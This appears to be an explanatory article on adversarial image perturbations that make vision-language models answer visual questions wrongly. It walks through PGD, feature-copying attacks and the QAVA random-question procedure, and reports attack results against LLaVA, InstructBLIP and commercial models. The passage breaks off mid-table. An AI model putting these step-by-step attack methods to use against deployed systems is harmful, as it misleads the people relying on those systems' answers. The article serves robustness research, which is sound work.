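# Image perturbations that mislead visual question answering whatever the question

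## How visual question answering works and how image attacks on it differ

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, written in ordinary language, often with a single word. In recent years the usual program for this has been a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Developers typically build one by joining an image encoder, which turns pixels into lists of numbers called feature vectors, to a large language model.

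Like other neural networks, VQA models can answer wrongly when an attacker changes a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. With an ordinary image classifier, the attacker knows the task in advance because the classifier performs only one. In VQA, the user picks the question, and the attacker may have to alter the image before anyone has asked it. Some perturbations mislead the model even on questions the attacker never saw, while others affect only one answer.

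### The task and its score

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and collected a large dataset for it. Crowd workers wrote three questions for each image, with instructions to stump a "smart robot" that could already recognize objects and scenes, and ten other workers answered each question. Three of the paper's example questions would suit a single photograph of a pizza. "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" requires a close look at the texture of one patch. "How many slices of pizza are there?" requires little more than the outlines of the slices. "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" requires searching for meat and knowing that a vegetarian pizza has none. A perturbation that made the cheese unrecognizable might leave the slices countable. Agrawal and colleagues remarked that visual questions "selectively target different areas of an image", and much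 of the later argument about attacks concerns how far that is true inside a model.

Many of the experiments on modern models use the second version of the dataset, VQA v2. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced it because models could score well on the first version while largely ignoring the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and a program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on them. An expectation formed from the question alone is called a language prior. To weaken it, the team showed workers a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Workers found none for 22% of the questions. The finished dataset has 1,105,904 questions about 204,721 photographs, by the VQA project's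 count. The balancing reduced the prior but did not remove it. A model that received only the question scored 48.21% when Goyal and colleagues trained and tested it on the old data, and 43.01% when they did both on the new data. The 43.01% is a question-only baseline, the accuracy a model reaches with no useful information from the image.

Scoring has to allow for the fact that people word things differently. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, found that all ten annotators agreed on only 33% of VQA v2 questions. The basic formula is

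score = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of people who gave exactly the model's answer. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official script first evens out trivial differences (capital letters, articles, "two" against "2") and then averages the formula over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out. Suppose two of the ten gave the model's answer. In eight of the ten calculations both are still present and the score is 2/3; in the other two only one remains and it is 1/3. The average is 0.6. The same arithmetic gives 30% for one matching person, 90% for three, and 100% for four or more.

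The fall in a model's VQA score under attack is a different quantity from the share of its answers that changed. Jolly and colleagues describe a question about how some vegetables have been cut, which four people answered "diced" and two "cubed". An attack that moved a model from "diced" to "cubed" would lower its score on that question by 40 points, although the second answer is arguably just as accurate. If six people say "no" and four say "yes", an attack can flip the answer without lowering the score.

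### Where the question meets the image

If the question can keep damage to unrelated parts of the image from affecting the answer, it must do so at a specific point in the model, which differs between designs.

The older designs use attention over image regions. Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, built a model called MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge. A convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per region. A separate network turns the question into a vector of 2,048 numbers. At each grid location MCB merges the two vectors, using a compressed form of the product in which every number in one multiplies every number in the other, and from the result it predicts a weight for that location. If vᵢ is the feature vector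 at location i and aᵢ its weight, the model forms the sum

v̂ = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, where the weights aᵢ add up to 1.

The model then merges v̂ with the question a second time and picks one of 3,000 common answers. It therefore first combines the question with the image only after computing the feature grid. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to v̂, however much a perturbation changes its features. But the weights depend on both the features and the question, so a perturbation can change them too.

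In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) gave the question a larger role. Their model, N2NMN, assembles a new network for each question out of small reusable modules. For "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" it predicts the layout count(relocate(find())), which can be read as finding the ball, shifting to the things that match it in size, and counting them. The find module multiplies the image's feature map by a vector computed from the question's words and outputs a map of where to look. The question therefore determines which computation the model runs before it is combined with the image. As in MCB, though, it is first combined with the image at a feature grid that a convolutional network has computed without using the question.

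BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a small network called a Q-Former between an image encoder and a large language model. The Q-Former is an alignment module, the part of a vision-language model that converts image features into input for the language model. It has 32 learned query vectors, which take in information from the image features through cross-attention, where each query draws on some features more than others. One of the encoders the team used outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers per image, and the Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer then resizes the 32 vectors, which are placed before the text in the language model's input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this arrangement of two frozen models connected by a trainable module as a reusable template.

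Without special training for VQA, BLIP-2 passes the question only to the language model, so the 32 vectors are the same whatever anyone asks. When Li and colleagues trained the model further on VQA data, they also fed the question into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the queries and steers them toward the relevant regions of the image. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) call BLIP-2's ordinary way of extracting features "instruction-agnostic". Their own model always feeds the question into the Q-Former, but its image encoder still runs without the question.

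LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has the simplest connection between image encoder and language model. It multiplies each feature vector from the image encoder by a matrix, which gives the vector the same length as those that represent words. The language model then receives the resulting sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, together with the text. The later LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small neural network but kept the same order of steps (*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, 2023). LLaVA does not select image content for a particular question until both are inside the language model.

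For all their differences, these five models have one thing in common: the question never enters the image encoder. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, make this explicit in their notation. With x for the image and q for the question, one can write the model as

f(x, q) = h(e(x), q),

where e is the image encoder and h is everything after it. For a given image, e(x) is the same for every question. A perturbation changes it once, and h then determines how much of the change reaches each answer.

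### How an attacker alters the pixels

An attacker who could change the image without limit could simply replace it, so experiments fix a budget. Call the perturbation δ, so that the altered image is x + δ. The most common rule is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no single number in δ may be larger than ε in either direction. A digital image stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, and so they write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range: a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The rule limits how far each value moves and puts no limit on how many values move, and an attack will typically use that freedom across the whole picture.

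Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, use 8/255 as their normal setting and describe the result as almost imperceptible. Their strong setting is 0.2, or 51 levels out of 255, which makes the noise obvious. Zhang and colleagues say that a careful viewer may still detect the change at 8/255.

The standard way to find a damaging δ within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes as follows.

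1. Start from the original image, usually with a little random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
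4. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with y for the correct answer and Π for the projection in step 5, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ, q), y)) ).

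Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss here. Cui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use 20 rounds with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Without the initial noise, a red value of 120 that the gradient kept pushing upward would reach the limit of 128 after four rounds and stay there. In the other sixteen rounds, the value can fall again if the gradient reverses, which can happen because the gradient at one pixel changes as the other pixels change. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one step. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which both teams also run, controls the size of the change by subtracting a distance penalty from the loss, which balances damage against visibility.

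The question q appears in this procedure only in the loss, which need not be computed from the model's final answer. Cui and colleagues compute their loss from the image encoder alone, pushing the image's features away from those of a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep", so they need no question. Zhang and colleagues maximize the distance between the Q-Former's outputs for the perturbed and clean images. In InstructBLIP, computing those outputs requires a question, but it can be arbitrary.

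PGD uses gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model's internals. This is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. One common approach is to compute the perturbation on a different model whose weights are available and hope that it transfers to the target. Success on the attacker's own copy of a model is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the attack would work on a system whose weights are secret.

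Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong or changed answer, while a targeted attack must produce an answer t that the attacker chose in advance. PGD can be made targeted by lowering the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a targeted definition of success against MCB and N2NMN. The model must return t, and the root-mean-square change over the whole image must not exceed a bound B, set to 20. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the size of B implies, this limit is much looser than 8/255, under which the root-mean-square change can never exceed 8 levels. It also lets individual pixels change by much more than the average. Success rates under the two limits are therefore not directly comparable.

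### Three scopes of attack

The remaining difference is how much one perturbation has to cover. In the untargeted case, and with δ always inside the budget, the narrowest aim is a question-specific perturbation. The attacker has one image x and one known question q, and looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ, q) ≠ f(x, q).

A question-agnostic perturbation is also made for one image, but the attacker does not know what anyone will ask. A single δ has to satisfy the same inequality for as many questions q as possible, including questions not used to compute it. In practice, the attacker picks stand-in questions q₁, …, q_N and runs PGD on the sum of their losses. An image-universal perturbation is the most general. The attacker computes one δ that should also work when added to images not used to compute it, so that the inequality holds for as many pairs (x, q) as possible.

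The definitions can't usefully require more than "as many as possible", since some questions have answers that no change to the image is likely to shift. Targeted versions replace the inequality with f(x + δ, q) = t, but a single target answer t makes less sense as the range of questions widens. For example, "yes" doesn't answer a "how many" question. Zhang and colleagues aim for wrong answers, but mention earlier work that avoided this problem by aiming for replies like "don't know", which fit almost any question.

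These names describe what the attacker aimed at, but a perturbation may have broader effects. A δ made for the cheese question might also make the model miscount the slices. Carry-over is the effect of a perturbation on questions other than those used to make it. Measuring it requires images with many questions, which are scarcer than one might expect from the size of VQA v2. Of the 40,504 images in its validation set, more than 18,000 have only three questions, and about 50 have fifty or more.

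Cui and colleagues argue that the damage an attack does depends largely on the question, because models hold up well when asked about something other than the attacker's target. In the photograph that opens their paper, an attack aimed at two sheep made LLaVA answer wrongly about the sheep but not about other things. The form h(e(x), q) gives some reason to doubt this argument, because every question draws on the same altered features and nothing in the mathematics confines the damage to the target. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations using random questions unrelated to the image, and report that these lower scores on questions the attack never used. Both sides must also account for answers that depend little on the image. Under attack, LLaVA still answered "resting" when asked why a cow was lying down, and Cui and colleagues suspect that it could have guessed this from the wording. Counting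 the answers that stay correct therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish good guesses from answers based on image content the attack did not reach.

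## The view that the question limits the damage

Most questions about a photograph can be answered from only part of it. A model can tell whether it is dark outside mainly from the sky, so an attacker who has used the allowed pixel changes to make a plane unrecognizable may have left enough of the sky intact for a right answer. Confinement is the general claim that an attack harms only the answers that depend on the image content the attacker targeted.

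The encoder's features are the same for every question, but different questions can still draw on different features. Write s(e(x), q) for the score that the model gives to the right answer to question q, and Δ for the change that a perturbation causes in the encoder's output. As long as Δ is small,

change in s ≈ ∇ₑ s(e(x), q) · Δ,

where the gradient ∇ₑ s measures how strongly the right answer's score depends on each feature. The attacker fixes Δ once, but the gradient varies with the question. If the features that matter for the sky are not the ones that Δ changes, the product is close to zero and the answer stands. This can happen even if the attack alters pixels across the whole picture. The approximation gets worse as Δ grows, though, so one would expect confinement to weaken at large budgets.

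### An attack on the main object

The case rests mostly on an experiment by Cui and colleagues, who attacked only the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder called CLIP, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a related one, EVA-CLIP. Developers train these encoders alongside a text encoder so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar vectors, which lets the pair serve as a classifier. For the VQA v2 photographs, the team encoded "a photo of a sheep" and the equivalent phrase for every other object class, then scored each class by how similar its phrase was to the image. The attack altered each photograph to raise the loss for the correct label, which named the main object. The team gave the altered photographs and the dataset's questions to the full models only after the attack.

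Their most damaging results on VQA v2 come from APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. At the strong setting, a budget of 0.2, CLIP's accuracy at picking the right label fell from 89.21% to 0.15%, and LLaVA's VQA accuracy on the same images fell from 78.43% to 44.60%. At the normal budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell only to 67.41%.

The attacks harmed captioning far more than question answering. To test captioning, Cui and colleagues aimed the attack at the average of five human captions per image and asked the model to describe the altered picture. They then searched all the captions in the test set for the one most similar to the model's description, and counted a success if it was one of the picture's own five. Ordinary PGD at 8/255 cut InstructBLIP's success rate from 37.82% to 1.9%, while the same settings cut its VQA v2 accuracy from 76.07% to 56.33%. To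 explain the difference, they conjectured that a model withstands the attack better when the question is not about what the attacker targeted, and that extra text in the prompt helps it.

This comparison changes several things at once, including the target of the attack and the strictness of the scoring, since a roughly correct description can still lose to the caption of a similar scene. In a cleaner comparison from the same paper, the team asked each model to name the main object in photographs altered by the same label attack as for VQA v2. The table gives accuracy in percent under APGD.

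| Model and task | No attack | 8/255 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, naming the main object | 87.51 | 52.06 | 8.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQA v2 questions | 78.43 | 67.41 | 44.60 |
| BLIP-2, naming the main object | 86.47 | 31.39 | 2.37 |
| BLIP-2, VQA v2 questions | 66.94 | 52.51 | 40.69 |
| InstructBLIP, naming the main object | 89.89 | 22.35 | 2.18 |
| InstructBLIP, VQA v2 questions | 76.07 | 58.83 | 39.60 |

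The paper's best evidence that the question limits the damage is that, under the strong attack, LLaVA kept 9% of its accuracy at naming the main object but 57% of its accuracy on VQA v2. Many VQA v2 questions presumably concern the main object too, so the true gap between questions about that object and other questions could be wider.

### Which questions survived

Cui and colleagues grouped the VQA v2 questions by their opening words to see where the losses were largest. Under APGD at 8/255, LLaVA lost most on questions that begin with "what", such as "what room", "what animal" and "what color", and much less on those that begin with "is", "has" or "can". The pattern was similar under PGD for all three models. They took the "what" questions to be about the main object and its direct attributes, and the others to be mostly about peripheral aspects of the scene. They added that the peripheral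 questions demand more complex reasoning, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

A question's opening words are only a rough guide to its subject. If an attack on the main object harmed only questions about that object, "What room is this?" should have survived, since it concerns the whole scene, yet it belongs to the group with the heaviest losses. "Is the sheep lying down?" would count among the survivors even though it is about the sheep. Questions with "is", "has" and "can" also tend to take yes or no for an answer, which a model can often get right without a usable image. Sorting the questions by subject would have made the breakdown far more informative.

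Models do fail yes-or-no questions when the attack covers more of the scene. Cui and colleagues also used POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are present. The images had no labels, so the team had LLaVA write a one-sentence caption for each and aimed the attack at that caption. Under the strong APGD attack, InstructBLIP's score fell from 82.83% to 52.00%, about the same as random guessing.

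The individual examples only partly support this view. After the strong attack on a photograph of a plane, LLaVA's general description had nothing to do with the picture. It could still say whether the photograph was taken at sunset, but it got the color of the plane wrong. This is what we would expect if the damage were confined to the attacked object, as in the sheep photograph, where only the questions about the sheep failed. A white cockatoo fits less well, because LLaVA identified the bird as a human but still correctly gave its color as white. (BLIP-2 answered "orange".) A question can also depend on the attacked object without asking what it is. In a picture of a frosted pastry, LLaVA reported a bowl of shrimp and then said that the meal was healthy. The second error may have followed from the first, since the answer would be sensible if the food were shrimp.

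### Whether the aim explains the gap

The attack in these experiments contained no term for the sunset question, so its failure on that question is weak evidence that an attack aimed at it would also fail. Cui and colleagues came close to making this objection when they concluded that attacks made for one task are "not universally effective" against these models and called for research into new attack strategies. Zhang and colleagues started from a similar observation when they designed QAVA, their attack for unknown questions.

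An attacker who targets the question does much more damage with the same perturbation budget. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) computed gradients through the whole model and attacked the correct output for each task. At 8/255, APGD cut the VQA v2 accuracy of a LLaVA model with a 13-billion-parameter language model from 75.39% to 33.56%, a loss of 42 points. Cui and colleagues' label attack left a model of the same size at 67.41%, a loss of 11 points. Some of the difference arises because Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran 100 rounds and Cui and colleagues ran 20, and the two teams also tested on different samples. The gap still suggests that targeting the question makes an attack considerably more damaging, and to that extent it supports the view that the question limits the damage.

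The same experiments weaken the argument from captions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched each attack to the task, attacking captions when they tested captioning and answers when they tested VQA. Captioning performance still fell more. The model's CIDEr score, which measures how far a caption agrees with human ones and can exceed 100, fell from 123.71 to 6.98, a loss of 94%, compared with 55% on VQA v2.

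Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, found much the same with an attack that did not target any object, caption or question. It pushes the feature vector of every image patch away from its original direction. At 4/255, it reduced caption scores on COCO photographs by an average of 94.5% and VQA v2 accuracy by an average of 45.2% across two LLaVA models and OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model. If VQA held up better than captioning only because attackers had aimed at the wrong content, the gap between the two should have closed in both studies. It stayed wide in both, so something other than the content attackers aimed at must account for a large part of it.

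Mei and colleagues suspect that the models rely less on the image when answering questions than when writing captions. They measured attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. The average weight on the user's instruction was 0.47 in VQA and 0.35 in captioning, while the average weight on the image was 0.08 and 0.10. This is a hint at most, because the difference for the image is small and attention weights do not establish how much an answer depends on a given part of the input. Another possible explanation is that models can guess from the question's wording, which keeps VQA scores from falling to zero even though caption scores can.

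The encoder's 0.15% is also misleading, because it makes LLaVA's 44.60% look like a remarkable recovery. Under the strong Carlini–Wagner attack, CLIP's accuracy fell even lower, to 0.04%, yet LLaVA still named the main object 77.10% of the time and scored 75.16% on VQA v2, about three points below normal. The encoder's classification accuracy can evidently fall to almost zero while most of the information in its features remains usable.

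The reason is probably which features the attack targets. CLIP compares an image with a phrase using a single summary vector, the class token, but LLaVA's language model receives the vectors for the individual patches instead. An attack on the label therefore affects LLaVA only through its side effects on the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues found that, at 4/255, an attack on the class token alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's score on VQA v2 from 74.5% to 50.0%, while an attack on the patch vectors lowered it to 38.4%. So part of the resilience that Cui and colleagues observed in LLaVA may have come from attacking the class token rather than from the question.

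### Hiding one object and checking on another

Attacking one object in an image and checking the effect on another tests confinement more directly. Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*, did this with captions. They chose 50 photographs with two foreground objects each, attacked CLIP, and captioned the results with CLIP-Cap, which writes captions from CLIP's features. When they only lowered the image's similarity to one object's label, that object was missing from 90% of the captions and the other was present in 78%. When they added a loss term that raised the similarity to the second object, the first was missing from 94% and the second was present in all of them.

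The damage stayed mostly on the target, but it spread to the other object in about a fifth of the photographs unless the attacker took steps to prevent it. Because no question was involved, whatever selectivity there was must have come from the features, which counts against the view that the question limits the damage. When Daw and colleagues used only the second term of the loss, which strengthens the object they meant to keep, the other object was missing from 76% of the captions, although nothing in the loss called for hiding it. This shows how closely the two objects are linked. The study was small, with fifty images and a check for matching words, but it is one of the few that measured the effect on an object the attack was not meant to hide.

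Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, offer an explanation for the spillover. By the last layer of CLIP, attention has mixed information from across the image into each patch's vector. When the team plotted where randomly chosen patches drew their information from, the maps spread over unrelated regions. A patch that covers the sheep therefore also carries some information about the field, and vice versa. To change one object cleanly, the team had to attack the "value" vectors instead, which each patch supplies to the last attention step before that step mixes them. These matched particular words better, with similarity to "dog" peaking at 0.28, against 0.22 for the ordinary patch vectors.

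Their results also bear on the gap between captions and questions. For each image, they had GPT-4o write three questions about the attacked object that did not name it. Answers and captions scored 1 if the model reported the attacker's substitute, 0 if it reported the original object, and 0.5 for anything in between. The attack averaged 0.567 on captions and 0.560 on questions across four models, so the gap nearly disappeared. Confinement predicts this, since every question was now about the attacked object. But the questions were also open-ended and worded to conceal the answer, which would have left little room for guessing, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

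### Tests on newer models

The contrast between VQA and captioning has since become more or less accepted. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss on VQA as only slight. That fits the Carlini–Wagner results for LLaVA, but hardly fits a fall from 78.43% to 44.60%. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which covers both tasks, calls LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder "completely vulnerable" to untargeted attacks. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also reports severe vulnerability at 8/255.

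*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports small losses even when the attacker aims at the question, but the attack was probably weak, so the results are little evidence of how models withstand a competent one. Under PGD at 8/255 on 500 VQA v2 samples, LLaVA-1.5-13B dropped from 87.4% to 79.0%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision from 42.8% to 33.0%. Llama lost 10.4 points at a budget of 4/255 but only 5.4 at 128/255. The larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a search that worked properly would have done at least as much damage with it. Llama's starting score was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports.

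Nie and colleagues tested their attack on commercial models, using perturbations computed on other encoders at 16/255. On the questions, the attack scored 0.405 against GPT-5, 0.440 against Gemini 2.5 and 0.217 against Claude 4. Some of their sample captions from GPT-4o still describe the surroundings, such as the black office telephone next to an object misidentified as an apple. But all the questions were about the attacked object, so the scores do not measure how often the models still interpreted the rest of the scene correctly.

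The closest thing to a repeat on a recent open model is *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026). The researchers altered photographs so that Qwen3-VL would report a different object, such as a cat instead of a dog, and tested each altered image with four separate prompts. They optimized one attack on a single prompt, which asked for the main object. That attack worked well on that prompt and on a yes-or-no question about whether the false object was there, but mostly failed when the prompt asked for a one-sentence description or whether the real object was there. The share of images on which the model named the false object, confirmed it and denied the real one stayed at around 24% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255.

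So an attack on one question still leaves Qwen3-VL able to answer others correctly, as it did with the three older models that Cui and colleagues tested. The original explanation does not carry over easily, though. All four prompts were about the same swap in the same picture, and the attack failed on some of them anyway, so the model cannot have resisted it by looking at a part of the image that the attacker had ignored. Questions about the background are not necessarily safe either. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defense, includes VQA v2 examples in which attacked models got wrong whether a scene was in daylight, much the kind of question that was still answered correctly for the plane photograph.

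Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also tried the opposite approach, an attack that uses no prompt and pulls the vector at every position toward the vector at the same position in a picture of the new object. At 4/255, the model confirmed the new object in 80.6% of cases, but the new object fully replaced the old one, by the same three-part standard, in only 38.2%. In one successful replacement, the model described a tabby cat from the target picture lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original dog photograph, even though the attack had targeted the entire image.

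## The view that damage to the image representation reaches every question

The image encoder never receives the question, so a question about the sheep and a question about the weather start from the same feature vectors. An attacker who damages those vectors damages the evidence for both answers, without needing to know what anyone will ask. Part of this view follows from how the models are built, but most of the disagreement is about whether damaged features lead to wrong answers.

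### What the design guarantees

Suppose that two images, x and x′, have exactly the same features, so that e(x) = e(x′). Then, for every question q,

f(x′, q) = h(e(x′), q) = h(e(x), q) = f(x, q).

Apart from any randomness in how the model picks its words, it has to answer any question the same way for both images, because h receives the same input both times. This is true however h combines image and question, and however well its attention finds the relevant region.

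To make a model treat a photograph of a sheep as a photograph of a kitchen, an attacker can search for a perturbation δ that makes e(x + δ) equal to the kitchen photograph's features. If the search succeeds, the model will answer every question as if it had received the kitchen photograph. Some answers will still be right, since a question such as "Is there a car in the picture?" may have the same answer for both photographs.

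The equation guarantees that equal features give equal answers, but h can ignore a difference in features and still give the same answer. Most untargeted attacks on the encoder only push the features away from their original values, so the equation doesn't guarantee that they change any answer. They depend on h being sensitive, for every question, to the particular change they cause, which the confinement view disputes.

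Exact equality is also more than a search will normally achieve. Let r be the distance that remains between e(x + δ) and the kitchen's features, and suppose that moving the features by r changes the score of any answer by at most L·r. Let m be the lead of the kitchen's best answer over the runner-up. In the worst case the best answer loses L·r and the runner-up gains L·r, so the answer is certain to stay the same as long as

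2·L·r < m.

Both L and m depend on the question. The answer to "Is this indoors?" probably has a large lead and stays the same despite a poor match, while a count of five plates rather than six may change. The bound is of little use for predicting numbers, because L can be enormous in a neural network (if it were always small, tiny perturbations would do no harm). But it does suggest that imperfect copies should fail first on questions where the lead is small.

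The argument weakens if the encoder also takes the question as input. The features are then e(x, q), and matching them for one question doesn't guarantee a match for another, so the attacker would have to match them for every possible q. InstructBLIP is a partial case. Its image encoder takes only the image, so the guarantee holds for that encoder's output. Its Q-Former also takes the question, so an attack on the Q-Former's output that works for one question may not work for others.

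For attacks that spoil features rather than copy them, there is a further worry that the damage might vanish before it reaches the language model. Mei and colleagues proved that it cannot when the alignment module is a single matrix W, as in the original LLaVA. If Δ is the change in the patch vectors, then

‖ΔW‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and σ_min(W) is the factor by which W scales the direction it shrinks most. LLaVA's matrix turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it has room to preserve every direction. The team measured σ_min at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which would mean that a change always keeps at least 60% or so of its size. The proof does not cover the small neural network that LLaVA-1.5 has in place of a single matrix, however, or a Q-Former, which compresses the features and must discard something. And even where the proof applies,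 it stops at the language model's input and cannot tell us whether the answer changes.

### Copying another picture's features

The first direct test came from Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*. Their hypothesis was that if a model's feature extractor cannot tell two images apart, the whole model cannot either. Given a photograph x, they searched for an image z that minimizes

‖e(z) − e(x)‖² / n,

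where n is the number of values in the features. The search starts from a black image and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, for 2,000 rounds in the VQA experiment. The photograph itself would be a perfect solution, but the search does not find it, because a convolutional network discards much of the spatial detail in its input. The result is a noisy image with almost no measurable resemblance to the photograph.

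This attack succeeds when the model gives the noisy image the same answer as the photograph, whereas most attacks succeed when the answer changes. The VQA model was N2NMN, the modular network of Hu and colleagues, in which the question plays a large role after the image features are computed. In one example, the model answered from a single noisy image that there were four hands, that the place was a school and that the photograph was not recent, the same answers it gave for the original. When asked the same questions about a plain black image, it answered one, a kitchen, and yes.

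The test used 1,000 photographs with 5,208 questions. Chaturvedi and Garain discarded 1,707 of the questions because N2NMN gave the same answer for the black image as for the photograph, so a match might only reflect language bias. On the remaining 3,501, the answer for the noisy image matched the answer for the photograph 3,049 times, or 87.1%. Since the search never used a question, this is good evidence that N2NMN's answers depend on its image features. The figure may be somewhat too high, because a yes-or-no question stayed in the sample only if the black image had produced the opposite answer, so anything that flipped the answer counted as a success. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, for matches on specific answers like "school".

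They also showed, with an image classifier, that the features need not match exactly. The classifier, i-RevNet, maps each image to a set of features that no other image shares, so an exact match is impossible. They changed each pixel value of a starting picture by at most 2 levels out of 255, trying to match the features of a picture from another class. The classifier assigned the altered picture to that class in 86 of 100 cases, and in all 100 when the limit was 10 levels.

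Noise disguises the attack poorly, so a second version starts from a natural photograph of a tray of food and adds a δ that brings its features close to those of the picture to be copied. A person still sees the tray of food. N2NMN gave the same answer as for the copied picture on 72.8% of the questions, after a similar filter. This version is much closer to an attack that someone might use. The lower rate is expected, because the pair limited the noise by cutting the number of rounds to 500 and making the steps smaller.

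The noise was still visible, with an average strength equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 11 levels out of 255. The question-specific attack of Xu and colleagues, run from the same starting photograph, needed a change of about 5 levels and succeeded every time. That attack can stop as soon as the wanted answer appears, whereas copying features requires matching all of them, including those irrelevant to every question in the test. But copying needs only one run per image, however many questions are asked. That run took 36.5 seconds, compared with 8.77 seconds per question for the question-specific attack, so copying is faster for five or more questions about the same image.

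A more serious limitation is that the copy works only for the encoder the attacker used to make it. Chaturvedi and Garain demonstrated this with two captioning models that use different encoders. They altered the photograph of the tray of food 1,000 times, each time to match one encoder's representation of a different photograph, then gave the altered images to the other model. It produced only 15 different captions, all describing the tray of food. The guarantee depends on e, and there is no reason to expect images that match under one encoder to match under another.

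Copying also seems to be much harder on recent models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used nearly the same objective on four of them, with randomly paired photographs and budgets of 0.05 to 0.2, or about 13 to 51 levels. They asked each model for a one-sentence description and had another language model judge whether it fitted the target picture. The best success rate was 47%, on Granite-Vision, and the worst was about 2%, on Phi-3.5-Vision. When they only pushed the features away from the original, the description stopped matching in at least 93% of cases on every model, even at the smallest budget. The low copying rates may partly reflect a weak search, since the rate on Phi-3.5-Vision did not rise with the budget. The experiment also tested descriptions rather than answers to questions. Still, the results are a problem for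 the argument from equal features, because it guarantees an effect on every question only when the features are copied, which is hard within a small budget. It gives no such guarantee when the features are only pushed away from the original, which is much easier.

### Attacking with irrelevant questions

Zhang and colleagues designed QAVA to corrupt features rather than copy them. It targets the output of InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which requires questions to compute, so they drew questions at random.

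1. Draw N questions from the 214,354 in the VQA v2 validation set, without regard to what the image shows.
2. For each question, compute the Q-Former's output for the clean image.
3. Add a little random noise to the image and compute the output for the altered image with the same questions.
4. Take the mean squared difference between the clean and altered outputs, averaged over the N questions.
5. Change the pixels by one PGD step so as to increase that difference, and go back to computing the altered outputs.

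With Q for the Q-Former, the quantity to maximize is

(1/N) · Σᵢ mean[ ( Q(e(x + δ), qᵢ) − Q(e(x), qᵢ) )² ].

The attack does not use a correct answer, so the questions can be nonsensical for the image. If a question asks what color the bus is and the photograph shows a kitchen, the Q-Former still produces 32 vectors, and the attack can still shift them. The attack also does not need to run the language model, which cuts the memory needed by about 80%.

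The main test used 32 images with 50 questions each. The table shows scores for InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-7B language model under a PGD attack at 8/255.

| Questions used to compute the perturbation | VQA score |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.00 |
| 1 random question | 45.70 |
| 5 random questions | 43.59 |
| 10 random questions | 44.85 |
| 25 random questions | 44.07 |
| All 50 test questions, same loss | 44.41 |
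| All 50 test questions, loss on the model's answers | 42.41 |

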